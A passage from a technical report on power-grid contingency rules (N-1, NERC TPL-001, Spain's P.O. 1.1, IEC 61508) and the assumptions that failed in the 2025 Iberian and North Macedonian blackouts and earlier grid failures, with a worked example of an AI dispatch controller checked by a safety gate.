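| P6 | Loss of a line, transformer or similar element, readjustment, then loss of another | Yes |
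| P7 | Loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

In every category, the grid must remain stable, with no cascading failures. If a study shows that it would not meet the requirements, the planner must produce a corrective action plan. Planners simulate only the events in the table that they expect to have the most severe effects, and they must be able to explain their selection. A planner who misjudges an event's severity can therefore leave a dangerous one out of the study.

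The standard also lists extreme events outside these categories, including the loss of a whole substation, of every line along a shared route, or of a gas pipeline that feeds many power stations, as well as wildfires and successful cyberattacks. Planners study the extreme events they expect to be worst. If a simulation ends in a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, but the standard does not require them to adopt any.

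The loss of two lines in the three-line region could belong to any of three classes. If the lines share towers and fail together, the event is P7. If the second line fails after the AI has readjusted the generators for the loss of the first, it is P6. If the second fails before the AI has readjusted them, it is an extreme event. For the P7 event, the company could plan for automatic equipment to disconnect 80 MW of demand, which would leave the last line carrying 100 MW, instead of cutting imports to 100 MW in advance. This costs much less than running generators every day, but some customers would lose power when the lines failed, and the plan depends on the equipment working within seconds.

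None of the eight categories includes a wrong command from a controller, whether a person or an AI.

### How the lists change

Under the 1998 version of P.O. 1.1, in BOE (1998), the 30-kilometre threshold applied to every double-circuit line. Spain relaxed this rule partly because, when a new connection to France opened, tests showed that it was one of the main limits on how much power the two countries could exchange. CNMC's *Acuerdo por el que se emite informe sobre la propuesta del operador* (2016), the energy regulator's opinion on the proposed change, records the discussion. The operator found that most past double-circuit failures involved old lines and that such failures were becoming less common, which it attributed to newer switchgear, protection and insulation. The regulator accepted the 50-kilometre threshold for newer lines but wanted the operator to publish which lines each threshold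 covered. UNESA, an industry association, said that it could not identify the technical advances that were supposed to justify the change.

The North American list of contingencies grew when the current version of TPL-001 widened category P5 to cover single points of failure in protection systems, according to *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*, a webinar for the companies that must comply. The requirements took effect in July 2023, but Texas RE (2024), which oversees compliance in Texas, noted that companies had extra time to develop corrective plans for those failures. Federal regulators then ordered a further standard for extreme heat and cold. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) attributes the order to a gap in TPL-001. The new standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, has its own table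 of contingencies.

A guarantee that refers only to "N-1" or "the applicable standard" can therefore change meaning without anyone editing it. The company running the three-line region should attach the dated list of failures to its guarantee.

### Single failures in industrial plants

Nuclear engineers use a similar rule, the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to do its job even if one of its components fails. The American regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, count several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure. Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators and needs only one. If both draw fuel from the same tank, contaminated fuel can stop both, and that counts as one failure, so the plant does not meet the criterion even though it has a spare generator.

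The single-failure criterion can require a plant to withstand more than one failure, because the starting conditions may already include one. Criterion 17 of the same regulations, as reproduced on What Is Nuclear, requires a plant's own power supply to be sufficient without the outside grid and to work despite a single failure. The designer therefore has to assume that both the outside grid and a component of the plant's own supply have failed.

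Counting failures with a shared cause as one does not help a designer find the shared causes. *Item C-13*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission record of a safety concern, lists several kinds of multiple failure whose probability and consequences cannot be predicted using the single-failure criterion. They include domino effects and the use of the same sensor for both control and protection.

In chemical plants and refineries, the usual term is hardware fault tolerance, from the international standard IEC 61508. *Concepts and Requirements*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines it as the ability of a hardware subsystem to keep performing its function despite faults. With a tolerance of 0, a single fault can cause the loss of the function. The refining magazine PTQ (2024) gives the example of two level transmitters connected to a controller that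 shuts the plant down if either one detects danger. If one transmitter fails, the other can still trigger the shutdown, so the tolerance is 1.

The number of failures a system can tolerate depends on the function being protected. The textbook chapter describes three shutdown valves in a row on one pipeline, any of which can stop the flow. The tolerance is 2 for stopping the flow but 0 for keeping it going, because a single valve that closes by mistake stops the pipeline. Most plants can accept an unnecessary shutdown, but a guarantee for a region's electricity supply is meant to prevent one.

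Hardware fault tolerance also differs from N-1 in that engineers state it separately for each subsystem. If the sensors, the logic and the valves each have a tolerance of 1, the safety function survives three simultaneous faults if each is in a different subsystem, but it can fail after two faults in the same subsystem. A company that uses an AI controller in both a plant and a grid should therefore not treat "fault tolerance 1" as equivalent to "N-1".

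### Fixed lists or estimated risk

A fixed list is a deterministic rule, so an event either counts or does not, regardless of how likely it is at the time. Under P.O. 1.1, the list includes two old circuits that share towers for 31 kilometres but not two that share them for 29, although the danger is almost the same. A risk-based rule would take into account both the probability of each event and its consequences.

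The three-line region shows the appeal of considering how likely each failure is. Suppose two of its lines share towers and losing both would black out all 260 MW of demand for five hours. If each of the 1,300 megawatt-hours of lost supply costs customers €10,000, the blackout costs €13 million. Preventing it by importing less costs €4,000 an hour, which is worthwhile when the chance of losing both lines in the next hour is above about 1 in 3,250. That chance might be one in a million in calm weather, for an expected loss of €13 an hour, and one in a thousand in a severe storm, for an expected loss of €13,000 an hour. Operators with a fixed list of failures must therefore either include the double loss and overspend on calm days or exclude it and leave the region exposed during the storm.

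ASAE, a Spanish association of electricity traders and retailers, made much the same argument in the 2016 consultation. It said double-circuit failures are so unlikely that the operator should reconsider the rule for them on lines of any length and apply it only when forecast weather greatly raised the risk, but the regulator did not go that far.

One reason for caution is that nobody knows the probabilities in the calculation well. If the true chance in a severe storm is 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the precaution is not worth its cost. Two particular lines may fail together only once in a century, so their own record is almost no help in estimating the chance tonight. The Spanish operator could pool data from its whole network, but a falling national average does not give the risk on one route in one storm. The cost of a blackout is also uncertain, especially if the blackout could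 spread.

A fixed list is also easier to enforce. An operator can check the system against it within minutes and get a yes or a no, and an investigator can repeat the check afterwards. Neighbouring grids can compare their lists, which the EU guideline requires them to keep coherent. With a risk-based rule, every costly precaution leads to an argument about how likely a failure is, and whoever pays for the precaution has a reason to argue that the failure is unlikely.

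These reasons become stronger when an AI controls dispatch. A controller that minimises expected cost will import the most power where the estimated risk is lowest. Some of those estimates will be low only because they are wrong, so the controller will tend to take the most risk where the estimates are most mistaken. A gate can check a proposed action against a fixed list of failures by rerunning the power flows, but it has no comparable way to check a probability.

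Existing rules combine the two approaches. NERC's categories generally allow worse consequences for rarer events, a rough way of weighing risk. P.O. 1.1 lets the operator apply stricter criteria in bad weather or during major public events. IEC 61508, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain, requires a calculation showing that a safety function meets its reliability target, and also limits the design to ensure enough fault tolerance. An engineer may still have to install two sensors even if the calculation gives an excellent result for one.

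For the three-line region, the company could keep a fixed list of events as a minimum and use estimated risk only to add to it. Overestimating the risk would then waste some fuel, but underestimating it would still leave the region with the protection of the fixed list. Using estimates to remove events, as Spain did in 2016, saves more money, but an underestimate can then take away some of that protection.

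## The 2025 blackouts in Iberia and North Macedonia

Two European blackouts in the spring of 2025 tested rules like these. On 28 April, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. North Macedonia lost power on 18 May. In both cases the voltage rose too high, and relays disconnected generators or transformers one after another. The operators had prepared mainly for overloaded lines and shortages of generation.

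ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the Iberian blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), experts from two unaffected grid operators chaired the panel. It published its 472-page final report in March 2026.

### A morning of unstable voltage

In Spain at the time, only nuclear, coal, gas and hydroelectric stations had to adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage at a target. Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that almost every other grid with a large share of renewable power gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago.

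The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, scheduled ten conventional units (three nuclear and seven gas-fired) to control voltage on 28 April. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* records that one of them, in the south-west, broke down the evening before. Red Eléctrica kept another unit running to control voltage in Andalusia, but only until two in the morning. EPRI found that fewer units were scheduled to control voltage that day than on any other day in 2025.

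The day was sunny, Spain was exporting up to 5 gigawatts, and midday prices were zero or negative. Some renewable plants cut their output when the price fell below zero and raised it when the price recovered. Each change in output also changed how much reactive power the plants absorbed, which changed the voltage. From 9:00, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network fluctuated more. Shortly after 10:30, it approached Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts in one part of the network.

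At 12:03 the grid began to oscillate, with voltage, frequency and power flows rising and falling about every second and a half. At two substations in Extremadura, in the south-west, the voltage swung by more than 31 kilovolts between peak and trough. The oscillation lasted almost five minutes, and the panel traced it to the power electronics of plants in one area of southern Spain. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which large areas of the European grid swung against each other.

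Staff followed a procedure that the Spanish and French operators had agreed in advance. After the first oscillation they cut exports to France by 800 MW, set the direct-current link with France to a constant 1,000 MW and reconnected five 400-kilovolt circuits. These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and each reconnected line adds more. According to EPRI, the voltage also rose because most conventional stations were already running near their minimum output, so the cuts fell on renewable plants, which then absorbed less reactive power.

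Staff had also switched off some shunt reactors while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. Only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use by 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

### From 12:32 to the collapse

At 12:32:00 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts. The table is based on two articles. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the final report, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) covers the panel's earlier factual report.

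| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect (208 MW). Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of wind and solar generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
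| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic equipment starts cutting off customers. |
| 12:33:20 | The connection to Morocco opens. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the Iberian grid collapses. |

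The three large losses totalled 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. Each one made the next more likely, because a plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and relays disconnected other plants, which raised the voltage again. EPRI gives the power factor of the renewable plants as between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt it generates, so the loss near Granada would have removed up to 72 megavars of absorption, and the three losses together up to about 410.

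Rooftop solar panels added to the voltage rise when they disconnected. The homes beneath them drew power from the grid instead, so some transmission lines carried less power. Those lines then consumed less reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

With so much generation gone, the frequency fell. Both countries' defence plans, which are automatic measures meant to stop a cascade, then disconnected pumps and customers. The plans worked as intended, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers restores the balance between generation and demand, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. EPRI thinks this may have made the overvoltage worse.

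More reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade in Iberia. Many commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the energy in heavy spinning generators that slows a change in frequency, but the panel found in simulations that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

### Four assumptions that did not hold

Red Eléctrica had counted on the conventional stations to absorb reactive power as instructed. The panel found that several large generators fell short of the Spanish rules, which required them to meet their target value at least 75 percent of the time. They faced no financial penalty for this. Even full compliance would not have guaranteed that the units were absorbing reactive power at 12:33. According to EPRI, a unit complied if 75 percent of its five-minute samples in each hour were correct, so it could miss its target for a quarter of an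 hour, ten times as long as the whole collapse took, and still obey the rule.

Another assumption was that relays would disconnect plants only when the voltage exceeded the permitted range. In Spain the margin was small, because the 400-kilovolt network could run at up to 435 kilovolts and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Portugal's network had an upper limit of 420. The panel also found relays with thresholds below those in the rules, and others that disconnected plants immediately instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

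The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, well within limits. Its relay measured the 220-kilovolt side, where the voltage was too high. Such transformers have tap changers, mechanical switches that adjust the ratio between the two sides. EPRI suggests that some voltages rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds, faster than tap changers can follow. The relay may therefore have worked as its owner had set it to. Red Eléctrica's interface with such plants was on the 400-kilovolt side, so a study of that side alone would not have predicted the disconnection.

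Planners also relied on small solar installations staying connected. They would not list a single rooftop system as a contingency, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor or control most of these installations. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, show that rooftop systems disconnected as the transmission voltage rose. The investigators could not determine how much of the 317 MW increase in net demand came from these disconnections. If most of it did, the disconnections mattered about as much as the Granada transformer.

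The operating plan assumed that staff would have time to switch the reactors by hand. Only 57 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of the Granada transformer. Staff had already carried out more than a hundred switching actions affecting voltage that morning. EPRI notes that control room software typically repeats its security calculations every five or ten minutes, so a quick series of actions can outpace the calculations.

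Even the official scale for grading incidents assumes that voltage problems develop slowly. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces part of the panel's report and shows that Spain's overvoltage did not count as a violation, because the voltage was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

An AI controller with authority over the reactors could have switched them within seconds, solving the shortage of time. But an AI that scheduled power stations by the Spanish rules would have overestimated how much reactive power they would absorb, just as Red Eléctrica did. It would also have had no better information about the relay settings or the rooftop solar panels.

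### The dispute over responsibility

In its June 2025 account, Red Eléctrica blames power plants for the blackout, which it attributes to a series of circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It found that some plants disconnected when they should not have and that others did not absorb the required reactive power. It says it planned the day "always assuming that all groups [generating units] comply". In its view, the shunt reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that the power stations were required to provide.

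Whether the Iberian blackout went beyond N-1 depends on whether the later disconnections count as separate events. The Granada transformer was a single loss of 355 MW, which an N-1 study has to cover. Even the 2,500 MW of generation lost by 12:33:18 was less than the 3,000 MW that continental Europe's fastest reserves must be able to replace. If the later disconnections were separate events, the sequence was far beyond N-1. If the first loss caused them, they were part of the same contingency, and a study using the true relay settings and reactive power might have predicted them. A study that used the values in the rules would have shown the plants staying connected.

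Red Eléctrica's defence resembles a conditional guarantee whose condition was not met. It may show that the operator followed the rules, but it means that the plan gave no protection if the plants fell short. There had been warnings in earlier years, when, EPRI reports, the voltage repeatedly exceeded its limits and sometimes disconnected generators or customers.

The large electricity companies blame Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) quotes Marina Serrano, president of their association, Aelec, who argues that Red Eléctrica ran the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional generators that spin in step with the grid. She also says it failed to correct a weakness in voltage control despite many warnings. The Spanish government also holds that Red Eléctrica scheduled too little voltage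 control. The unit that broke down in the south-west is important evidence for this view, because Red Eléctrica had no substitute for it running at midday.

Much of the technical work in the dispute comes from parties with an interest in the result. INESC TEC (2025), a research institute in Porto, and a consultancy used data from Aelec's members to prepare a presentation that contests the accounts of both Red Eléctrica and the government committee. They call their conclusions preliminary and note that only Red Eléctrica has some of the data needed for a fuller analysis. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the largest electricity companies, paid for EPRI's review, and Iberdrola supplied measurements. EPRI says it gives no opinion on liability or causes. The review's figures are still useful, but many of its criticisms concern Red Eléctrica's decisions, such as not starting any hydroelectric stations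 to damp the oscillations.

The expert panel is more independent, although its members included one person from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, CNMC. It had no mandate to assign liability. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, said "there is no single cause" (Euronews, 2026). The panel found that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade, but this does not settle the argument, because Red Eléctrica could have provided them by scheduling more units, and the units already running could have provided some by absorbing the reactive power they were supposed to.

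CNMC, which has to decide who broke the rules, stated in March 2026 that the grid had the regulatory tools and mechanisms to guarantee supply at the time of the blackout (CNMC, 2026). But it also recommended safety margins for voltage limits and regular inspections of protection systems, which suggests that it saw weaknesses in the rules too. In October it reprimanded Red Eléctrica over coordination. It also warned that no one had ever fully tested the process for restoring supply, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

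Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. Only three cases allege very serious infringements, and they concern Iberdrola, a nuclear operator and Redeia, which owns Red Eléctrica. On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated the first proposed fines, which were for minor infringements.

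### Many faults or one shared cause

Wind and solar plants generating 2,010 MW disconnected within 21 seconds. If high voltage disconnected most of them, the losses were a common-cause failure, and the same thing could happen whenever the voltage rises that far. If the plants had disconnected for unrelated reasons, the blackout would have been extraordinary bad luck, which no reasonable list of contingencies would have included.

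There is good evidence for a shared cause. Overvoltage relays disconnected the Granada transformer and some of the later plants. In the record of the Spanish parliament's inquiry, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, a speaker said that overvoltage had also disconnected installations on 22 April, six days before the blackout, and that some of the plants affected that day were among the first to disconnect on 28 April. The speaker took this as a sign of common vulnerabilities.

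The evidence is incomplete, though. In October 2025 the panel did not know why the plants near Badajoz, or most of those that followed, had disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the final report as stating that some plant owners still could not supply fault recordings. Many clocks were also too inaccurate to establish the exact order of events.

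Both descriptions are partly right. A relay with too low a threshold is faulty, but the fault has no effect until the voltage rises. Different companies had installed such relays at different times, so the faults may have arisen independently. They still took effect together because the same voltage rise affected all the plants. The fixed power factor was a shared weakness from the start, since one national rule applied it to every wind and solar plant.

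In Kopetz's terms, the plants of south-western Spain were close to being a single fault-containment region for overvoltage. In a list of single transformers and power stations, they appear as many separate regions. Red Eléctrica could instead have simulated an event in which, for example, the area's voltage reaches 418 kilovolts and every plant with unverified relay settings disconnects. It would have needed records of which settings had been checked, including those at substations that belong to neither Red Eléctrica nor the plants.

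### North Macedonia

North Macedonia's blackout three weeks later took hours to develop. A separate ICS Investigation Expert Panel found that the 400-kilovolt network had regularly exceeded its normal limit of 420 kilovolts since February. From mid-April it also exceeded the short-term limit of 440 kilovolts almost daily. On mild spring nights, people used little electricity, so the lines carried little power and produced more reactive power than the grid could absorb. The national operator, MEPSO, had no reactors to absorb the excess. It had disconnected one 400-kilovolt line and adjusted the protection of its transformers, but on 18 May the voltage still approached 450 kilovolts at several substations.

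At 02:26, overvoltage relays disconnected two of the transformers that connect the 400-kilovolt network to the 110-kilovolt network, which supplies all the country's customers. Staff had both back in service by 02:52. One disconnected again at 02:59 and the other at 03:34, and attempts to reconnect them failed. At 04:59 the two networks separated completely. The 110-kilovolt network could not sustain itself and collapsed, losing about 485 MW of demand and 313 MW of generation. The 400-kilovolt network stayed live throughout. Supply was back by 07:47.

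Two and a half hours passed between the first disconnection and the blackout, so faster decisions alone would probably not have prevented it. MEPSO lacked equipment that could absorb enough reactive power. Spare transformers were little help because they all had overvoltage protection and were exposed to the same high voltage.

The regional centres forecast excessive voltage at every 400-kilovolt node but still rated the grid N-1 secure, because that rating did not depend on voltage. They used a grid model from 13 May because MEPSO had not supplied one for 18 May. The investigators nevertheless found that the voltages measured at the substations closely matched the day-ahead forecast, so the forecast was good enough to show the danger. A model that MEPSO's state estimator helped to produce after the blackout fitted the measurements much less well. The region's process for coordinating maintenance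 also ignored voltages, although it checked currents.

A gate around an AI controller could make the same mistake. Suppose that on a mild spring night the three-line region uses 110 MW and generates 80 MW of it locally. Each line carries only 10 MW, and if two lines fail, the last carries 30 MW, less than a third of its limit. A gate that checks only line flows would report that the region meets both N-1 and N-2. But the lightly loaded lines are producing reactive power, and if the reactors are off, the voltage may already be above its limit with no equipment out of service. Raising local generation, the right response to losing a line on a winter evening, would unload the lines further and could push the voltage higher.

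Protection against one kind of fault can weaken protection against another. MEPSO disconnected a line to lower the voltage, which left fewer lines to share the load if another failed. Red Eléctrica reconnected lines to damp oscillations, which raised the voltage. A fault model that covers only one of these dangers can make such an action look safe. The gate on an AI controller therefore needs to check voltages as well as flows, before and after each listed failure, and reject a starting state already outside its limits.

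MEPSO's defence plan, like those in Spain and Portugal, focused on low frequency and on separation from neighbouring grids. It had no separate scenario for high voltage at times of low demand, although MEPSO had been dealing with that condition for months. Since the blackout, large solar plants have begun to absorb reactive power at night. MEPSO is also buying a 150-megavar reactor with automatic voltage control and plans to have it in service by 2027.

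## Earlier failures, sorted by the assumption that broke

In Iberia and North Macedonia, the operators' plans depended on assumptions about relays, reactive power and voltage. In earlier failures, other assumptions proved false, including some so basic that an author might not think to write them down, such as that the control room's alarms work.

### Operators know the state of the grid

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off 61,800 MW of demand in an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Official investigators found that at 15:05, an hour before the cascade, the grid could withstand any one of more than 800 contingencies, so it met the N-1 criterion. But N-1 also assumes that operators notice a loss and readjust before the next one, and the operators in Ohio did not notice the losses.

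FirstEnergy, the local utility, and MISO, a regional coordinator, were both watching the lines. At 12:15 MISO's state estimator gave a poor result because its model showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the estimator's five-minute timer back on. MISO noticed this at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again because another line had tripped at 14:02 in a neighbouring area and the model still showed it as in service. The estimator and the contingency analysis that used its results did not fully recover until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

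FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The server running it failed at 14:41, and the backup server took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. The operators did not know that they had no alarms, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. One of them dismissed a neighbouring company's report of a tripped line as inaccurate or irrelevant.

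Meanwhile, three 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. The rules gave operators 30 minutes to prepare for another loss, but the next two losses came after 26 minutes and nine minutes. Even a well-informed control room might have run out of time. By 15:46 the only remaining remedy was to cut at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that.

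The investigators made 46 recommendations. The most important was that Congress should make reliability standards mandatory, which it did in 2005.

When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the control room's chart recorders kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. An AI controller could be misled in the same way. If the data for the three-line region froze at 60 MW per line, the AI and its gate would both calculate that the region was secure, whatever was happening on the lines. The fault model therefore has to include a maximum age for measurements, and something other than the AI has to raise an alarm when new data stop arriving.

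Much the same combination cut power to Bosnia and Herzegovina, Albania, Montenegro and parts of Croatia for three hours on 21 June 2024. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on Balkans blackout in summer 2024* (2025), vegetation caused the first two short circuits, and none of the operators involved had an overall view of the region's grid. The investigators recommended better trimming of vegetation and more real-time data from neighbouring grids.

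### Someone performs the check

On 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double-circuit line across the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could reach the North Sea. E.ON and its neighbours had studied this outage for one o'clock the next morning, but the shipyard asked to bring it forward by three hours. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of grid operators that preceded ENTSO-E, E.ON's staff did no N-1 calculation just before the switching. They assumed from experience that the grid would still meet the criterion.

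The neighbouring operator, RWE, did run an N-1 analysis and found its own grid secure, but it did not simulate failures inside E.ON's grid. Investigators later ran the missing calculation and found that, with the Ems line off, losing either of two other lines would have immediately tripped a third, which connected the two companies' grids.

The relays at the two ends of that connecting line also had different settings. E.ON's would disconnect the line at 3,000 amperes and RWE's at 2,100. E.ON's dispatchers did not account for the lower figure, although RWE said it had supplied its settings in 2003 and mentioned them by telephone that evening. E.ON's own limits allowed up to 2,550 amperes for an hour, enough for RWE's relay to disconnect the line.

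At 22:10, with the line close to its limit, the dispatchers connected two busbars in a substation. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes, but again did not check with a calculation. The current rose by 67 amperes and the line tripped. Within seconds, a cascade of further trips split the continental grid into three parts. The western part was about 9,000 MW short, and more than 15 million households lost power. Operators rejoined the three parts after 38 minutes.

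The N-1 guarantee holds only if the grid starts in a secure state, and the grid was no longer secure once E.ON had switched off the Ems line. UCTE found that neither extraordinary weather nor a technical failure had caused the split. It recommended making regular contingency analysis mandatory, connecting it to the alarms, and including failures in neighbouring grids. It also recommended that operators simulate remedial actions in advance.

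The different relay settings would matter in the three-line region too. Suppose the region's own relays disconnect a line at 100 MW, but the national grid's relays at the far end disconnect it at 85 MW. With 60 MW on each line, all three are below both limits. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and both disconnect. A gate that uses only the region's settings would rate the starting state as N-1 secure, because 90 MW is below its 100 MW limit.

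### The list contains the element that fails

The continental grid split again on 8 January 2021. According to ENTSO-E's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), it began when a busbar coupler, a switch that lets power pass between two busbars, disconnected in the Croatian substation of Ernestinovo because it was carrying too much current. This left the lines to the north-west and the lines to the south-east on separate busbars, so the power took other routes and overloaded them. Modern Power Systems reports that a line in Serbia tripped at 14:04:48.9 and that the grid had split in two by 14:05:08.6, less than 20 seconds later.

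The cascade started when one switch, the coupler, opened, so the grid was not secure against that event. Either the operators left the coupler off their contingency lists, or their simulations were wrong about the effect of losing it, or nobody acted on the results. Omitting it is the easiest of these mistakes to make, because simplified network models often treat a substation as a single point and so have no coupler to remove.

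Adding the coupler to the list of simulated losses would solve only part of the problem. The coupler opened because its current was too high, so the software also has to check that current after every other simulated loss, as it does for a line.

Balkan Green Energy News' *How BiH, Croatia, Serbia TSOs reconnected two grid regions of Continental Europe* (2021) reports that the separation lasted about an hour and cut supply to 233 MW of customer demand. CEENERGYNEWS attributes the better handling partly to lessons from 2006 and the binding European rules that followed. The gap in the analysis could still have been large despite the small loss of supply. ACER's *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident 8 January 2021* (2021) notes that the expert panel made 22 recommendations.

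### Equipment behaves as its model predicts

On 28 September 2016, two tornadoes in South Australia damaged three transmission circuits almost simultaneously, in places about 170 kilometres apart. ESD News' *AEMO publishes final report on SA blackouts* reports that the voltage then dipped six times in quick succession. The wind farms were supposed to stay connected through such dips, but the turbines at eight of them cut their output once the number of dips within two minutes exceeded a preset limit. The state lost 456 MW of generation in less than seven seconds.

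More power then flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria, until the link between the states shut off to protect itself and all of South Australia lost power. According to SBS's *SA's blackout*, the Australian market operator, AEMO, found that the state could have avoided the blackout if the wind farms had kept generating. The storm had taken out more circuits than an N-1 rule covers, but the grid could have kept running without them.

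InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO as saying it did not know about the dip counter because none of the wind farm models it had received included the counter. A simulation or test with a single dip would not have revealed it either, because the turbines passed that test every time. The fault model needed to include a sequence of dips with realistic intervals between them.

AEMO made 19 recommendations and had already acted on three when it published them. These included more rigorous weather monitoring, which can warn of a storm but doesn't show how a turbine is set. To learn the settings, an operator has to get them from the owners or test the equipment with repeated voltage dips.

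### Losses stay within the secured amount

On 9 August 2019, National Grid ESO, then Britain's system operator, was holding reserves to cover a sudden loss of 1,000 MW of generation. At 16:52, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. National Grid ESO (2020) reports that protection cleared the resulting short circuit in under a tenth of a second and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later.

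Within seconds, however, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station had reduced their output, and relays had disconnected some small generators on local networks. These losses totalled 1,131 MW. The frequency fell so quickly that relays that respond to its rate of change disconnected another 350 MW of small generators. This brought the total to 1,481 MW, almost 50% more than the secured amount. Little Barford lost a further 397 MW over the next minute and a half, according to Current News' *Blackout investigation what went wrong at Hornsea One and Little Barford*. More than one million consumers lost power.

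The losses all followed the same lightning strike, and the last 350 MW disconnected because of the earlier losses. National Grid ESO called the combination "an extremely rare and unexpected event", a description that would fit unrelated losses. The secured amount was based on the largest single source, on the assumption that one disturbance would disconnect only one large source.

The reserves also left little margin for even a single loss. Some groups of providers delivered about 25 percent less than they should have. If every provider had fallen that far short, a reserve sized for 1,000 MW would have covered only about 750 MW. Utility Week reports that the largest single loss possible at the time was 967 MW. Ofgem, the energy regulator, did not think full delivery would have kept everyone supplied that day. The owners of the two large stations agreed to pay £4.5 million each, according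 to Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut*.

The small generators' share of such a loss is the hardest to estimate. The operator first put it at about 500 MW, but Ofgem estimated that small generators lost at least 1,300 MW over the whole event. Suppose half of the three-line region's 80 MW of local generation comes from small units that disconnect when the voltage dips. A short circuit that takes out one line would then also remove 40 MW of generation. Imports would rise to 220 MW, and each of the other two lines would have to carry 110 MW. The region would fail its N-1 test, but it would appear to pass if the list of faults had separate entries for the line and each small unit.

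### Demand stays connected

Grid planners have traditionally prepared much more for a sudden loss of generation than for a sudden loss of demand. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia using about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces this to a failed surge protector on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protection equipment correctly cleared each one within 66 milliseconds.

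Many of the data centres, much like the turbines in South Australia, had a control that counts voltage disturbances. A typical setting moves the data centre to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third and did not return for hours. The voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. Nobody lost power, because the data centres kept running on their own supplies.

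The surge protector was the only broken component, and each data centre's equipment had worked as its owner intended. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry created the shared weakness by copying designs from one campus to the next.

The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. A single line fault led data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect, which raised the voltage and caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect. That second step resembles the cascade in Iberia, except that demand was lost instead of generation. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, and PJM restored the balance within nine minutes.

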